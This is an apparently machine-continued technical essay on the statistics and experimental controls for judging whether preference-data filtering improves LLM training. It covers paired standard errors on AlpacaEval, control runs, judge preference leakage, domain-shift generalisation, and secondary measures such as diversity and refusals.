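A win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. If two models with win rates near 50% answered separate sets of 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and the gap would have to reach about 4.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

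Two models that answer the same prompts need a paired comparison, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and subtracting the results prompt by prompt removes this shared difficulty. If only model A beats the baseline on $a$ prompts and only model B beats it on $b$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

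Suppose both models win on 330 prompts, A alone on 100, B alone on 70, and neither on 305. A leads by 3.7 points. The paired standard error is 1.6 points, so the lead is 2.3 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which makes the same lead look like noise.

When a paper doesn't publish its prompt-level results, the paired standard error of a difference can be estimated from the standard error of one model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two are usually about the same. By this rule, five equally good models would differ by chance by about 2.9 points from best to worst on 805 prompts. The raw win rates in the margin sweep differ by 2.6 points, which looks much like what chance alone would produce, although the rule may be less accurate for win rates because Wang's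 data come from tests with right and wrong answers. A useful effect is still possible, since margin 3 beat margin 1 by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +6.

AlpacaEval's software prints a much smaller error beside the length-controlled win rate, at most 0.26 points in this study. Tsai and colleagues point out that this error measures only how well the length regression fits. A reader who mistook it for the sampling error would think a 2.4-point difference was certain.

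With 805 prompts and one answer to each, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same probability would take about 4,900 prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt often takes less work than adding prompts. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be detectable in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one that averages many answers per problem. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature to detect smaller differences, because that changes the behaviour under test.

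Standard errors on translated test sets also need correcting, because translations of the same question are not independent. On MGSM, a set of school math problems in many languages, this correction raised Miller's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A curator who tests a model on the same prompts in Dutch, German and French should treat the three versions of each prompt as one group.

### Control runs

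To find out what a filter did, the curator needs several training runs that differ from the filtered one in known ways.

| Control run | Training data | What the filtered run's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All pairs | The filter's whole effect |
| Random | As many pairs as the filter keeps, drawn at random | The effect of which pairs it keeps |
| Matched random | The same number, drawn so that tasks, answer lengths and sources of chosen answers match the filtered set | The effect of the margin apart from those traits |

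Suppose the unfiltered run wins 40% of comparisons, the random one 37%, the matched one 39% and the filtered one 41%. The filter's overall gain of 1 point combines a 3-point loss from having less data, a 2-point gain from the change in tasks, lengths and sources, and a 2-point gain from the margin. If the gain from the new mix of tasks, lengths and sources is large, the curator may do better to rebalance the dataset and keep more pairs. Matching the scores of the chosen answers as well would separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the chosen answers' quality.

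*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which introduced DNO, compares filtered data with unfiltered data. DPO on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs gave a win rate of 9.6%, and DPO on the 42,000 pairs with a rating margin of at least 1 point on a 10-point scale gave 11.6%. By Wang's rule, the 2-point lead is a little under two standard errors. The comparison didn't include a random sample of 42,000 pairs, and the filtered run took about 660 training steps against 980 for the unfiltered one, so lighter training could explain some of the gain. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) compares its selection method with both the full dataset and other selections of the same size. The title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of choosing pairs during training, suggests that a random sample can be a strong baseline.

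Filtered and random sets of equal size take the same number of steps per pass through the data. The unfiltered set takes more, so the curator should train on it twice, once for a full pass and once for the same number of steps as the filtered run. If the data are shuffled, the shorter run uses a random subset and can also serve as the random control, as long as its learning-rate schedule ends when the run does.

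Pairs with large reward gaps need a larger $\beta$, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes to the risk of overfitting. Using a single value can therefore favour one dataset over another. Tsai and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for all five margins, which may have suited some better than others. A fair test tries the same few values on every dataset and picks the best for each, using prompts outside the final test. Borrowed baselines, such as the plain DPO models in the MixDPO comparison, seldom meet this standard.

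Each configuration should also be trained with several random seeds, but Tsai and colleagues trained each one only once. The standard error over prompts doesn't include variation between training runs, and retraining on the same pairs in a different order can produce a noticeably different model. Wang found that on one question-answering test, changing only the training seed produced statistically significant differences more often than expected by chance. If the win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing single runs of two configurations adds 2.1 points of standard error, and using five runs of each reduces this to 0.9.

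Comparing two runs on identical data is a simple check of the whole procedure, since curation can't explain any gap between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, on two samples from the same model, along with equivalence tests. Equivalence tests are the right way to support a claim that a filter does no harm. The curator decides beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, perhaps 2 points, and makes the claim only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

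### When the judge also chose the data

None of these controls helps if the model that rated the pairs also judges the results. Suppose a fifth of the variation in a judge's rating margins comes from a bias, such as higher ratings for bold headings, and the rest from quality. On average, the bias accounts for a fifth of any margin. In the DNO sweep, the mean margin rose from 2.1 to 5.1 points, so the part due to bias would have risen from 0.4 to 1.0. DPO trains the model on both the bias and the quality difference, and the same judge gives higher scores for both. It also scores the random control, but the control's training data contains less of the bias, so the filter appears to improve quality more than it does.

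Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of inflation in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and had both models judge the two copies. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own copy exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that copy. The score was 23.6% after SFT. It was 5.2% when the two models only labelled preference pairs for DPO, which is closer to filtering. For win rates near 50%, 5.2% is 2.6 percentage points, about the whole range of the margin sweep.

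The size of the effect depends on the models involved. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as the two judges, it was close to zero. When the judge was a different model from the same series as the one that wrote the answers, it was still 8.9% after SFT. Much of the inflation comes from style. In a later test, the inflation fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model first rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits.

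In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote some of the answers, rated all of them, served as an opponent and judged the outcome. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead, the length-controlled gain fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. GPT-4o may be the better rater, or part of the larger gain may come from answers resembling GPT-4o's in ways that only GPT-4o scores higher. A judge from another model family or human verdicts on a sample of prompts would help settle this.

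### Gains that stay with the training prompts

A real improvement can still be limited to prompts like those in the dataset. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. They tested shifts from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

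The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's win rates against human-written summaries. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers using a reward model. In the last two rows, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the chosen summaries, and the human-written ones were always rejected.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
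| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT and DPO, Reddit pairs with the larger model's answers | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| SFT and DPO, news pairs with the larger model's answers | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Training with DPO on Reddit preferences added 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news. Most of the gain carried over, but a test on Reddit posts alone would have overstated the gain on news. GRPO and DPO do about equally well on news. Karouzos and colleagues recommend GRPO partly because its scores in the two domains are only 4 points apart, compared with 32 for DPO, but GRPO's gap is small because it gained little on Reddit. A curator should compare models by their scores on the prompts that matter rather than by the gap between domains.

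The last two rows are a good example of a control run. Switching from the original Reddit pairs to the larger model's news pairs added 20.4 points on news, but it changed both who wrote the chosen answers and what they were about. Switching to the larger model's Reddit pairs changed only the writer and added 4.8 points, so the other 15.6 came from using news prompts. Training on a tenth of the news pairs gave 77.1%, almost as good as training on all of them.

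The engineering-trained models seemed to do no worse on cooking questions under the judge's original instructions. When the researchers told the judge to mark down technical jargon that would be out of place in a kitchen, the DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a turkey, for example, the model had talked about containing fat and preventing smoke and fires.

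Safety was less predictable. Olmo 3 7B gave safe answers to 95.6% of requests about violence after SFT on the larger model's careful replies. Further training with DPO, using those same replies as the chosen responses, lowered this to 63.1%. Two other preference-tuning methods kept it above 95%, so the data alone can't explain the drop.

### What to measure besides the win rate

The model with the 78.5% win rate on news had also become repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much their meanings varied. The diversity score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit, and 0.07 after DPO on the larger model's news pairs. About 10% of the last model's summaries followed one template that opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The win rate didn't reflect this repetition because each summary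 reads well on its own.

Each of the following measures can reveal a change that a win rate hides.

| Measure | How to test it | Change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mean and median length, and the share of answers that reach the limit | Padding, or a few runaway answers |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones on the same topics | Lost safety or needless refusals |
| KL divergence | Sampled answers from each model | Equal win rates at very different distances from the reference model |
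| Diversity | Many answers to each prompt, and a count of common openings | Templates |
| Fluency | Native speakers compare about 100 pairs of answers, as in the Norwegian study | Translationese |
| System messages | Reworded, opposite and unfamiliar messages, and none | A preference that applies where it shouldn't |

Output length is worth checking even when the win rate corrects for it. In another DNO experiment, leaving out GPT-4o's answers lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points but the raw win rate by only 0.9, and the outputs became half as long. Whether those answers helped therefore depends on the length correction, which nobody has validated for outputs that long.

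More measures also mean more false alarms. Six measures at five thresholds give 30 comparisons, and on average one or two of them will pass a 5% test by chance. The curator should pick the main measure before training and repeat any surprising result with new seeds.
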